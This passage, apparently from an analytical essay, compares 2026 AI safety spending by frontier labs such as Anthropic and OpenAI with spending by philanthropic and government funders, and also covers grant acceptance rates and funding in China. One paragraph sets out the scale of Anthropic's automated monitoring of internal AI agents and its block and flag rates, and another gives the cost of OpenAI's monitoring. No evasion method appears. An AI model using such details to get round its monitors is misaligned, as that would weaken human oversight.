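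An estimate based on Anthropic's accounts is much larger. The company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, a trade publication. Subtracting $5.93 billion to $6.57 billion for compute leaves $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion for everything else, presumably mostly pay. If safety's share of that is 6 percent, the same as its share of compute, it costs $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion a year. A larger share is plausible because safety research needs a lot of staff time relative to compute. At 12 percent, the cost would be $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion a year.

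At $1.5 million per person, those sums would pay for 250 to 600 people at Anthropic alone, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's description of the whole industry's safety staff fitting on one plane. Olson was writing in March, so growth since then explains part of the gap, but differing definitions probably explain more. A count of safety roles misses engineers who spend one day a week on evaluations, while a percentage of the research budget includes data purchases and other costs that may have little to do with safety teams.

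A cautious low estimate for Anthropic is therefore 100 safety staff, costing $0.15 billion a year. The high estimate for staff is $0.9 billion. Adding compute brings the total to between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion for 2026.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of reassigning about 100 technical staff to safety. At $1.5 million each, that would add $0.15 billion a year to safety spending. The number reassigned doesn't show how many people already worked on safety. Adding 100 people would double a dedicated safety staff of 100 but increase one of 600 by only a sixth. The move will barely affect spending in 2026 because it came so late in the year.

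### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and what followed

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the base was fixed at the 2023 level while OpenAI's compute kept growing. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and that amount triples each year. Over four years, it has 4,000 units. Even if the safety team gets 20 units every year, it receives only 80, or 2 percent of the total.

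OpenAI does not appear to have given its Superalignment team even the compute it promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received it and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get compute.

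Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in a New Yorker profile that so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder reported his remarks in *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

How OpenAI allocates compute helps explain how a pledge can lapse without anyone formally cancelling it. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the paper that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted too little to test an idea properly. These complaints were not specifically about safety research, but under such a system a safety team needs approval for each request, regardless of what the company has publicly promised.

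Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account and said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment. In September 2026 he spoke to MIT Technology Review about moving 5 to 10 percent of compute towards safety. As with Anthropic's staff, the starting share is unknown. The shift would bring the total to 7 to 12 percent if the starting share were 2 percent, or 15 to 20 percent if it were 10 percent.

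Estimating the shift in dollars requires several assumptions. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors. The figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. If the whole $17 billion or so paid for compute, and half of the compute went to research, OpenAI spent about $8.5 billion on compute for research. Some of the money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which would lower the estimate, but the estimate also leaves out compute that OpenAI buys from other suppliers.

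| OpenAI, $ billion a year at 2025 scale | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compute before the shift (1 or 6 percent of research compute) | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Compute moved to safety (none or 10 percent) | 0 | 0.85 |
| Safety staff (100 or 300 people at $1.5 million) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Total | about 0.2 | about 1.8 |

The high column uses Anthropic's 6 percent as the starting share and Chen's upper figure in full. The low column shows spending if the shift has not happened yet. Both scenarios are based on last year's costs and are much less reliable than the Anthropic estimate. The combined total for the two companies is between about $1.1 billion and $4 billion a year.

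### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The other three labs belong to larger companies whose accounts do not list the cost of AI research separately. Their use of compute is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the computing power each of the five labs uses for research and for serving customers. The method counts the chips a lab uses rather than the chips it owns, because some labs rent most of their chips.

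According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together probably used less than half.

None of this shows how much went to safety. A lab that spends $10 billion on research compute would spend $100 million of it on safety if the share were 1 percent and $600 million if it were 6 percent, and no published evidence shows which is closer.

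Applying Anthropic's 6 percent to every lab would probably overstate their safety spending. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic because they were worried about how OpenAI handled safety, so Anthropic's priorities are unlikely to be typical. Google DeepMind has published alignment research for years, though, and may be near or above Anthropic's level. Google also designs many of its own chips, so the same experiment may cost it less than it would cost a lab that rents them.

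### What published papers can show

Another approach is to look at what the companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Of these, 1,178, or about 12 percent, dealt with safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while problems that arise once models are in use, such as bias, received less attention.

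The 12 percent includes the universities, so it is not the companies' safety share. The study's category is also broader than alignment. Even a figure for the companies alone would be a poor guide to their budgets, because one paper may need a few days of a researcher's time and another several million dollars of compute.

Selective publication further distorts estimates of safety spending based on papers. Labs have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret and fewer reasons to hide a new way of testing for deception. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 40 percent of its papers but 10 percent of its projects. Labs may also withhold safety findings that embarrass them or would help attackers, which biases the estimate in the other direction. Papers are therefore better evidence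 of which safety topics a lab works on than of how much it spends on them.

### Work that serves both safety and the product

Much of what labs do makes their models both safer and more useful. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do damage, and customers will pay more for it. Whether to count such work as safety spending depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of how much research might help with alignment should include it, whatever the company's motive, while an estimate of how much a lab gives up for safety should include only work the lab would not have paid for anyway.

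The choice of how to count shared work can change the estimate more than all the uncertainty about Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic has not said how much work its rule excluded, so suppose, purely as an illustration, that another 10 percent of its research compute is spent on work that helps safety and capabilities equally. At the spending rate of the first half of 2026, the strict count, which leaves out this shared work, comes to about $0.7 billion a year. Counting half of the shared work raises the total to $1.3 billion, and counting all of it raises the total to $1.9 billion.

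Anthropic's rule for evenly balanced work suggests that a project aimed mainly at safety counts as safety even if it improves the model somewhat. Such a project would not count under Dean and Larsen's stricter definition. Under that definition, Anthropic's share would fall below 6 percent, perhaps far below, because it is hard to study how a model works without learning something that helps to build a better one.

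Westover and Sheffield consider an even simpler rule that treats everything an AI company does as capabilities work. This rule would be almost impossible to cheat, but they prefer a narrower definition of capabilities work, partly so that companies can keep using compute to improve safety. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but a budget has to include such work, because fifty theorists who use hardly any compute would still cost $75 million a year at $1.5 million each.

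Companies also have an incentive to label more of their work as safety. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without deliberate lying once a published figure becomes a target. They suggest that labs publish descriptions of about 30 projects they don't classify as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used, and that an independent auditor check the results. They think an audit with extra safeguards could keep the error to around 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capabilities research, but the error would be about as large as the entire share that Anthropic reports for safety.

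Monitoring is the most expensive borderline case. About 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer, according to Raj. Infobae gives the flagging rate as one or two records per thousand, which implies that the system reads 50 million to 100 million a week. Anthropic's examples of safety work do not include monitoring, and the cost of monitoring may fall outside the 6 percent.

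Constantin reported that OpenAI puts the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent, which means monitoring uses about a sixth of the total compute for the work it covers. Applied to the whole $8.5 billion research bill assumed above, that overhead would add $1.7 billion a year, twice the largest amount that Chen's shift would move. It would add $170 million if monitoring covered only a tenth of that work.

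It makes most sense to include monitoring in a broad total for safety spending, because it helps people notice and stop an AI system that misbehaves. It should be left out of any figure for alignment research, because running a monitor is different from researching how to build a better one. Even calling it safety spending is debatable, since a company that runs thousands of agents on its own code would need something similar even if it cared only about profit, much as a bank needs fraud detection.

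Slowing capabilities research would not automatically send more compute to safety. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that agrees to slow down, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, counting customer traffic that the lab trains on as capabilities research. Serving customers takes about two-thirds of the freed compute, rising to 51 percent of the total. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the labs coordinate on a slower pace. It has discussed reserving compute for safety work, according to EconoTimes. Without such a rule, most of the freed compute could go to paying customers.

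## The two sums side by side

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together probably spend about three times as much on technical alignment research as governments and philanthropies spend on it outside the labs. For safety work of all kinds, the two labs probably spend about twice as much as these outside funders. Both ratios are uncertain because the low estimates for the labs are below the high estimates for outside funding, and a few defensible accounting choices would put outside funding ahead.

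### Putting grants and payrolls on the same calendar

Labs record costs as they incur them, so the comparable outside figure is the money researchers can spend during 2026. This can be much less than the headline sum, as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution shows. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. The announcement gives no end date, but if the firm part lasts three years, Resolution could spend $36 million a year. Because the grant came in July, about $15 million would fall in 2026, less than a tenth of the $160 million.

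Three years is a guess, but it fits Resolution's plan to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* offers $451,000 to someone who can lead a large area of work. Sixty people at that salary would cost $27 million a year, excluding compute.

The estimates below spread all of Coefficient Giving's commitments over two or three years and treat each year's grants as if they began in January. The January assumption overstates the outside total, because Coefficient made more than a third of its expected 2026 commitments in August. Some funders' figures don't need to be spread this way. For example, the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists only about $10 million for 2026 from the GTR AI Safety Fund, which has €50 million to give over three to seven years.

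Stock awards cause a similar problem on the labs' side. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes stock pay that Anthropic had awarded by the end of June but not yet recorded as an expense, mostly because the awards depended on its stock market listing. Anthropic expects to record $23.7 billion of this over an average of about 2.1 years and $3.1 billion over about 1.3 years, or roughly $13.7 billion a year.

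Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over twelve months. Revenue in that period was about $35.3 billion, so Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees, and the stock expense was about $2.6 million per employee per year. The accounts for the first half of 2026 included only $2.2 billion of stock pay, or about $0.8 million per employee at an annual rate, so estimates of staff costs based on those accounts are probably too low.

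### Matching the definitions

Coefficient's expected $1 billion is the largest item of outside funding, but its scope is unclear. Coefficient's update assigns it to technical safety, security and field-building. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Coefficient staff, describes a similar sum as AI grants from Good Ventures, with more to come from other donors. The bulletin calls it money for catastrophic risks. If the broader descriptions are right, a smaller part of it goes to alignment research. For alignment research, the table uses assumed shares of 24 percent in the low case, 40 percent in the middle case and 60 percent in the high case. The low figure matches the grants that are plainly technical.

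For the other private funders, the low and middle cases use the average of their 2025 and 2026 totals, as if every grant ran for two years. The high case uses the bulletin's 2026 figures in full, as if researchers received all the money that year. Each case also includes $90 million from government programmes.

The labs' low and high cases repeat the ranges already estimated. The middle case for Anthropic is $1 billion of compute plus 250 people at $2 million each. For OpenAI, it is 3.5 percent of an $8.5 billion research compute bill, or $0.3 billion, plus 200 people at $1.5 million each. The OpenAI figure leaves out the compute that Mark Chen spoke of moving to safety, because he spoke of it only in September.

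The $8.5 billion figure for OpenAI assumes that half of its compute goes to research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44 percent goes to running models for users. If the rest went to research, the figure would rise only to about $9.5 billion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September. A team that grew from 150 people to 265 would match that growth and average about 200, but OpenAI has published no headcount.

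Not all of the labs' safety spending is alignment research. Anthropic's 6 percent includes evaluations, and many evaluations test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Neither company publishes how much of its safety spending goes to alignment research, so the table counts half of it in the low case, two-thirds in the middle case and all of it in the high case. Under "all safety work", the table also includes OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, counted as $0 in the low case, $170 million in the middle case and $1.7 billion in the high case.

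| 2026, $ million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical alignment research** | | | |
| Coefficient Giving | 120 | 240 | 410 |
| Other private funders | 50 | 100 | 260 |
| Governments | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Outside total | 260 | 430 | 760 |
| Anthropic | 450 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| OpenAI | 100 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Two-lab total | 550 | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Lab dollars per outside dollar | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
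| **All safety work** | | | |
| Coefficient Giving | 510 | 590 | 680 |
| Other private funders | 300 | 400 | 850 |
| Governments | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Outside total | 900 | 1,080 | 1,620 |
| Anthropic | 900 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| OpenAI | 200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| OpenAI's monitoring | 0 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Two-lab total | 1,100 | 2,270 | 5,700 |
| Lab dollars per outside dollar | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Under the broad definition, the two totals still don't cover the same things. The outside total includes policy work and training courses, while the labs' total leaves out their policy staff and most of their security staff, for whom there are no figures. The labs' total also excludes Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. If each spent even $100 million, that total would rise by $300 million, more than half the low estimate of what labs spend on alignment research.

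### What could reverse the order

If the low estimate for the labs and the high estimate for outside funding are correct, outside funders spend $760 million on alignment research, compared with the labs' $550 million, and $1.62 billion on all safety work, compared with the labs' $1.1 billion. If instead the labs' high estimate and the low estimate for outside funding are correct, the labs spend about fifteen times as much as outside funders on alignment research and six times as much on all safety work.

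Outside funding for alignment research would exceed the two labs' spending on it if the share of their safety spending that goes to alignment fell from two-thirds, the middle-case assumption, to about a fifth. That is possible if most of their safety work is testing and safeguards, but it is hard to reconcile with how much alignment and interpretability research Anthropic publishes.

Smaller changes can together bring the labs' figure below outside funding. Suppose an analyst leaves out stock awards, because they cost a lab no cash, and counts only a salary of $350,000 for each of the 450 people. Pay then totals about $160 million. Suppose also that only a third of the labs' safety compute, or $430 million, passes Dean and Larsen's test, which excludes anything that also improves capabilities. Two-thirds of the sum of pay and compute is about $390 million, slightly less than the $430 million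 in outside funding. However, the same test would also exclude some outside research, so applying it only to the labs would bias the comparison.

Commitments matter more under the broad definition, where counting everything that funders promise in 2026 raises the middle outside total from $1.08 billion to about $1.7 billion. The labs' total is still higher, at $2.27 billion, but it drops to about $1.4 billion if only a third of their safety compute counts. Anyone who compares a year's announced grants with a strict measure of lab spending can therefore correctly calculate that outsiders now have more money.

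The high outside case also relies on forecasts that have already changed a great deal. The August edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast that Longview Philanthropy would give $350 million in 2026. By November the forecast had fallen to $200 million, and that $150 million reduction is larger than all the government money in the table.

It is harder to predict which sum will be larger next year. If Coefficient commits another $1 billion in 2027, its grantees will be able to spend between $780 million and $1 billion, up from about $590 million in the middle case. New donors could add far more. Ransohoff's estimate of new AI wealth suggests that donations could reach roughly $37 billion a year, and even 5 percent of that would put outside funding above the middle estimate of the two labs' safety spending for 2026.

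But the labs are growing too. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for compute. If half of that pays for research and safety keeps its 6 percent share, Anthropic's safety compute alone will cost about $2.1 billion over those months.

### What a dollar buys inside and outside a lab

Equal budgets do not buy equal amounts of research, because outsiders pay more for AI models and less for people.

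Outside researchers pay list prices for commercial models unless someone gives them credits or a discount. According to Sacra, Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model for demanding, long-running work, costs $50 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) At that price, $10 million buys 200 billion output tokens. When Anthropic's own researchers use the model, the company pays only what it costs to run.

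How much less depends on Anthropic's profit margin. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated the gross margin for the second quarter at about 44 percent, which implies a cost of 56 cents per dollar of sales. That cost looks too high given the accounts Anthropic published later. Revenue that quarter was 2.08 times the company's entire compute and infrastructure bill, so even if every chip had served customers, compute would have cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Over the first half of the year, the compute that served paying customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At 15 to 50 cents per dollar, $10 million buys a lab between 400 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens, two to seven times what an outsider gets. The lab's advantage is smaller if lost sales count as a cost.

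Heavy use of models now costs as much as a salary. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days a year, those rates come to $600,000 and $5.75 million.

Funding a researcher generally costs less at an outside group than at a frontier lab. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), a job advertisement, offers $250,000 to $445,000 in base pay plus equity. Resolution pays $236,000 to $930,000, well above the usual level for non-profits, but says it won't match the labs' equity. AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist/Engineer* offers $180,000 to $240,000 for remote work. UC San Diego's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Research Scientist/s (2026)* (2026), which covers research posts in many fields, lists $93,400 to $270,000.

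The next table shows how many researchers $10 million supports for a year. The lab pays each researcher $350,000 in salary and $1.5 million in equity, which is the average OpenAI award reported in December 2025. Running models costs the lab 15 to 50 percent of list price. The non-profit pays each researcher $346,000, which is Resolution's second-lowest salary, and the university pays $182,000, which is the middle of UC San Diego's range. Both pay list price for models. The figures leave out benefits, offices and other computing.

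| Model use per researcher, at list price | Lab | Non-profit | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 a day | 5 | 25 | 41 |
| $2,400 a day (OpenAI's median) | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| $23,000 a day (OpenAI's 90th percentile) | 2 to 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Outside money goes much further on work that relies mainly on people, such as mathematical theory. The non-profit has an advantage over the lab until each researcher uses roughly $7,000 to $12,000 of AI a day. Above that, the lab's savings on AI exceed its extra staff costs. Alignment research that relies on large teams of AI agents could reach that level soon, since the median OpenAI researcher's AI use rose by 62 percent between September and October.

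The result also depends on treating equity as a cost. If equity is excluded, the lab could support 15 to 23 researchers at OpenAI's median level of model use, compared with the non-profit's 11. Equity is a real expense for shareholders, but a lab that pays in shares keeps its cash for other things. Part of the non-profit's advantage comes from its researchers, who give up more than $1 million a year by not working at a lab.

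The lab's figures leave out some other benefits. Its safety researchers can reuse training code, computing clusters and unreleased models that other teams have already paid for. An interpretability team, for example, can study a new model without paying to train it. Outside groups have to rent or build what they need, although donated computing helps. In October Nvidia promised computing that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The outside totals above do not include this pledge, which averages $50 million a year.

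Outsiders may have lower overheads, but there is little evidence that they do. Resolution argues that a large organisation can spread the cost of security across many research projects, whereas small ones would each have to pay for their own. Grants also cost money to distribute. Lightcone Commons, for instance, adds 5 percent to cover its platform and the people who evaluate applications.

Freedom from product work is probably worth more. Resolution's founders, several of whom have worked at frontier labs or for the UK government, say that urgent problems with current models pull lab researchers away from other approaches. If each of the lab's five researchers in the table spends half the year preparing models for release, together they do only two and a half researcher-years of longer-term research. Some of that preparation will still teach them about alignment, and outside researchers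 have their own distractions, including fundraising.

### Why the estimates from 2023 are out of date

Estimates for 2023 put AI safety spending at about $46 million for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and about $32 million for all the companies combined. If those estimates are roughly right, the labs' lead is recent.

Both sums have since grown too much for the old ratio to be useful. Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 are about 22 times the 2023 figure, though some of that growth may come from counting security and field-building. The $32 million attributed to the companies would now pay for about 16 safety researchers at $2 million each, leaving nothing for compute.

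The companies have grown even faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* gives Anthropic's 2023 revenue as $41 million and its operating loss as $551 million, so running the company cost about $592 million that year. In the first half of 2026 it cost $17 billion, an annual rate 57 times as high. A lab growing at that pace could have halved safety's share of its budget and still increased its safety spending faster than Coefficient increased its grants.

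## The case that outside research is still short of money

Groups outside the labs probably spend about a third as much on alignment research as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and many people who run or fund those groups conclude that the groups need more money. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, argues that the enormous difference in capital between non-profits and frontier labs has long held the field back.

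### What Resolution argues and what it is buying

Resolution's founders believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, may arrive within a few years. They say the labs are building it very fast, with more resources and tighter feedback loops than outsiders have. A lot of relevant theory and careful experimental work happens outside the labs, but it moves at academic speed or is done by small non-profits. Resolution wants to do such work at closer to the labs' pace.

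Written out in full, the argument for more money has four steps:

1. The labs' wealth lets them make AI more capable faster than outsiders can work out how to make it safe.
2. Outside researchers have good projects that nobody pays for.
3. With more money, they could hire the people and rent the computers those projects need.
4. More money would therefore help outside research more than anything else would.

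Resolution does not go as far as the last step, but anyone who says that money is the binding constraint has to.

Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and compute needs. Resolution plans to spend the money on a large group of researchers who work closely together across several related areas, and on compute to run AI models that help with the reasoning and to carry out small and medium-sized experiments. It does not plan any large training runs. A small part of the other $108 million is for grants to alignment researchers elsewhere and for shared services that Resolution relies on.

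Even with this grant, if Resolution spends $36 million a year, its spending will be about 3.6% of the $1 billion that Anthropic may be spending on alignment research in 2026. But Resolution may not need to match Anthropic, because theory costs much less than experiments on the largest models, and no lab publishes what it spends on theory. It is also hard to judge from the size of the gap what another dollar would achieve.

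Resolution had its grant confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, which weakens the claim that the best teams lack money. Jacob Tsimerman's institute got $10 million approved in only 12 days, according to Coefficient. The terms of Resolution's grant also weaken the claim. Resolution has to hire researchers before it receives $52 million, up to a third of the grant, and it may never receive that money if hiring goes badly.

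### How many good proposals go unfunded

Programmes that invite applications reject most of them. The Alignment Project funded about one applicant in thirteen. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a website where AI safety projects look for donors, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants.

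Low acceptance rates alone do not show that alignment research is unusually short of money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a grant programme open to many subjects funded 42 of 654 applications. The organisers said they had turned down many great ideas, some for lack of money and others because they could not evaluate the proposal in enough depth or had conflicts of interest.

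| Programme | Applications | Awards | Share funded | Passed a first review but got nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | about 7% | 41 |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | 6% | up to 58 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | unknown |
| ACX Grants (general) | 654 | 42 | 6% | unknown |

The last column is better evidence because it leaves out the weakest proposals. UK AISI judged every application on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, shortlisted 101, and funded 59 percent of those. Funding the other 41 applications at the average award of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million ($25 million). Some of them probably deserved to be rejected, since expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals after the shortlisting.

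The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that reviewers at grantmaking.ai screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91. The 33 winners received an average of about $30,000 each, which used up the whole budget. If all the winners came from the endorsed group, funding the other 58 would have cost about $1.8 million.

Money clearly limited the Alignment Project in February 2026. Its original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects of average cost, and the £12 million from new backers paid for the other 27.

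However, funding every project in the table's last column would have cost only about $26 million. Coefficient committed 13 times as much in August 2026 alone. The field had enough money for these proposals, but the funders who had it had not examined them or did not want them.

People who think money is short have two good replies. The first is that lists of rejected applications understate demand, because researchers who expect a refusal don't spend weeks on a proposal. The second is that a funder's standard depends on its budget, so a proposal can fall below the standard just because the money ran out. Suppose a funder has $3 million and ranks ten projects that cost $1 million each. It rejects the fourth project, even if that project is almost as good as the third, but would accept it with another million.

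The clearest example is from 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its future income and put on hold about the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had already met its standard.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which relies on part-time recommenders, provides similar but weaker evidence. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications as a recommender in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them from groups outgrowing what the fund could support. He also warns that he didn't have time to investigate every exciting application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb.

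SFF's funding has since grown to meet some of that demand. SFF recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, after estimating in advance that it would recommend $14 million to $28 million. Its two funders evidently had more to give than the organisers expected. Some applications that the evaluators recommended still went unfunded, but the organisers blamed a confusing process.

Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to prioritize its most important bets. It says its main constraint is staff time, so these refusals are not strong evidence that outside research is short of money.

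### Individuals and very small projects

A researcher without contacts can apply for only a small part of the money. The funders that the bulletin marks as taking general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8 percent of the listed total. Coefficient invites proposals on certain subjects and ideas for new organisations, but it usually finds its grantees through its own research. The launch post *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* argues that existing funders give small grants the least attention. The round's awards ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and individuals could apply without setting up an organisation.

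Small grants became scarce in 2025. Until 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. In 2025 it recorded 20 grants worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 it closed. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, so a lack of donations may not explain the whole decline.

BlueDot Impact has since replaced much of this money with 1,276 grants, nearly all made in 2026. That is more grants than the Long-Term Future Fund used to make in six years, though they averaged only about $7,200. An application for up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot answers in five days on average.

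Some of BlueDot's grants pay for biosecurity work, events and travel rather than alignment research. The larger grants go to people changing careers or starting something new. An independent researcher who wants a second year's salary still has fewer places to apply. One of them, the Transformative AI Fund, had not published any grants by November.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) makes the best case for spending more on tiny projects. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", people who can make grants on their own judgement. In 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Another regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, and Long went on to found an organisation that has raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia's first funding was a $2,500 grant, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use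 its tools for studying the inside of AI models.

Manifund calculates that its stake in Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting altogether. The calculation treats a later grant from Coefficient like a rise in share price, so it measures fundraising success rather than the value of the research. It also appeared in a post asking for donations, and Manifund picked its examples from the grants that turned out best. Still, it doesn't take many such successes to justify a programme this cheap. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, about what the median OpenAI researcher's AI use would cost over three and a half years at list prices.

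### Groups that want more than one funder

Some well-funded groups are short of money from sources other than Coefficient. Resolution currently has only one funder, Coefficient, and hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research also relies on a large Coefficient grant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient acknowledges in a reply to the writer Scott Alexander that money from other sources is scarcer.

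A second funder protects a group if the first one changes its mind, which can happen quickly. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant three days after announcing it, because of public statements the recipient had made. Small groups can depend on a single person for money. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney, raised $150,000 of bridge funding through Manifund, all from one regrantor. Having several funders also gives researchers more chances to convince somebody, which matters most for unusual ideas.

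Other private funders do not give enough for every Coefficient grantee to diversify. For each grantee to get at least half its budget from elsewhere, those funders would have to match Coefficient's $1 billion. They expect to give about $850 million in total in 2026, or about $440 million on the cautious estimate, and much of that goes to groups that Coefficient does not fund.

Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in more donors. It says that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes. That makes grantees less dependent on one family's fortune, but the donors rely on the same advisers, so a group those advisers dislike gains little.

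Having several donors also helps less if they all lose money at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth in AI. He asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted quoted an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

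If a group has two funders, each with a 10 percent chance of stopping its support, and the two risks are independent, the group has a 1 percent chance of losing both. If both funders would stop only because of the same crash, that chance is 10 percent, and the second funder adds no protection. Money from a new donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI would therefore be worth more to such a group than the same sum from another lab shareholder.

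### Independent research in China

Independent safety research has even less money in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which received an early grant through Manifund, writes that the field there has "basically no money" and that this shortage holds it back more than a lack of concern about AI. Safety research can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but in China it is more of a hobby.

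Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, worth a total of $2.2 trillion. But the Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and encourages donors to support causes the state already approves of. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and more than 60 percent of donations went to health and education.

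Foreign donors cannot easily make up the difference. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad but came to raise that share within China. Astralis includes China in its plans for Asia, but the only Asian grantee it names is in Singapore.

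China nevertheless produces a lot of safety research. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the country's output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026. Chinese universities do much of the work that non-profits do in the United States, and Tsinghua University opened a safety hub in July. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which also builds its own models, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database. Companies are starting to pay for safety work too. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that ByteDance's AI unit is recruiting ten researchers for a new alignment team.

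China's counterpart to the UK's AI Security Institute has not made up the funding shortfall. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. It started without its own budget and staff, according to ChinaTalk.

Chinese researchers have no way to spend years on an idea that no university, company or ministry has approved. Money would help them, but the main limit on independent research in China is permission to fund it. The law keeps most foreign money from reaching these researchers, so another $10 million for an American foundation would do little for them.

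### From particular groups to the whole field

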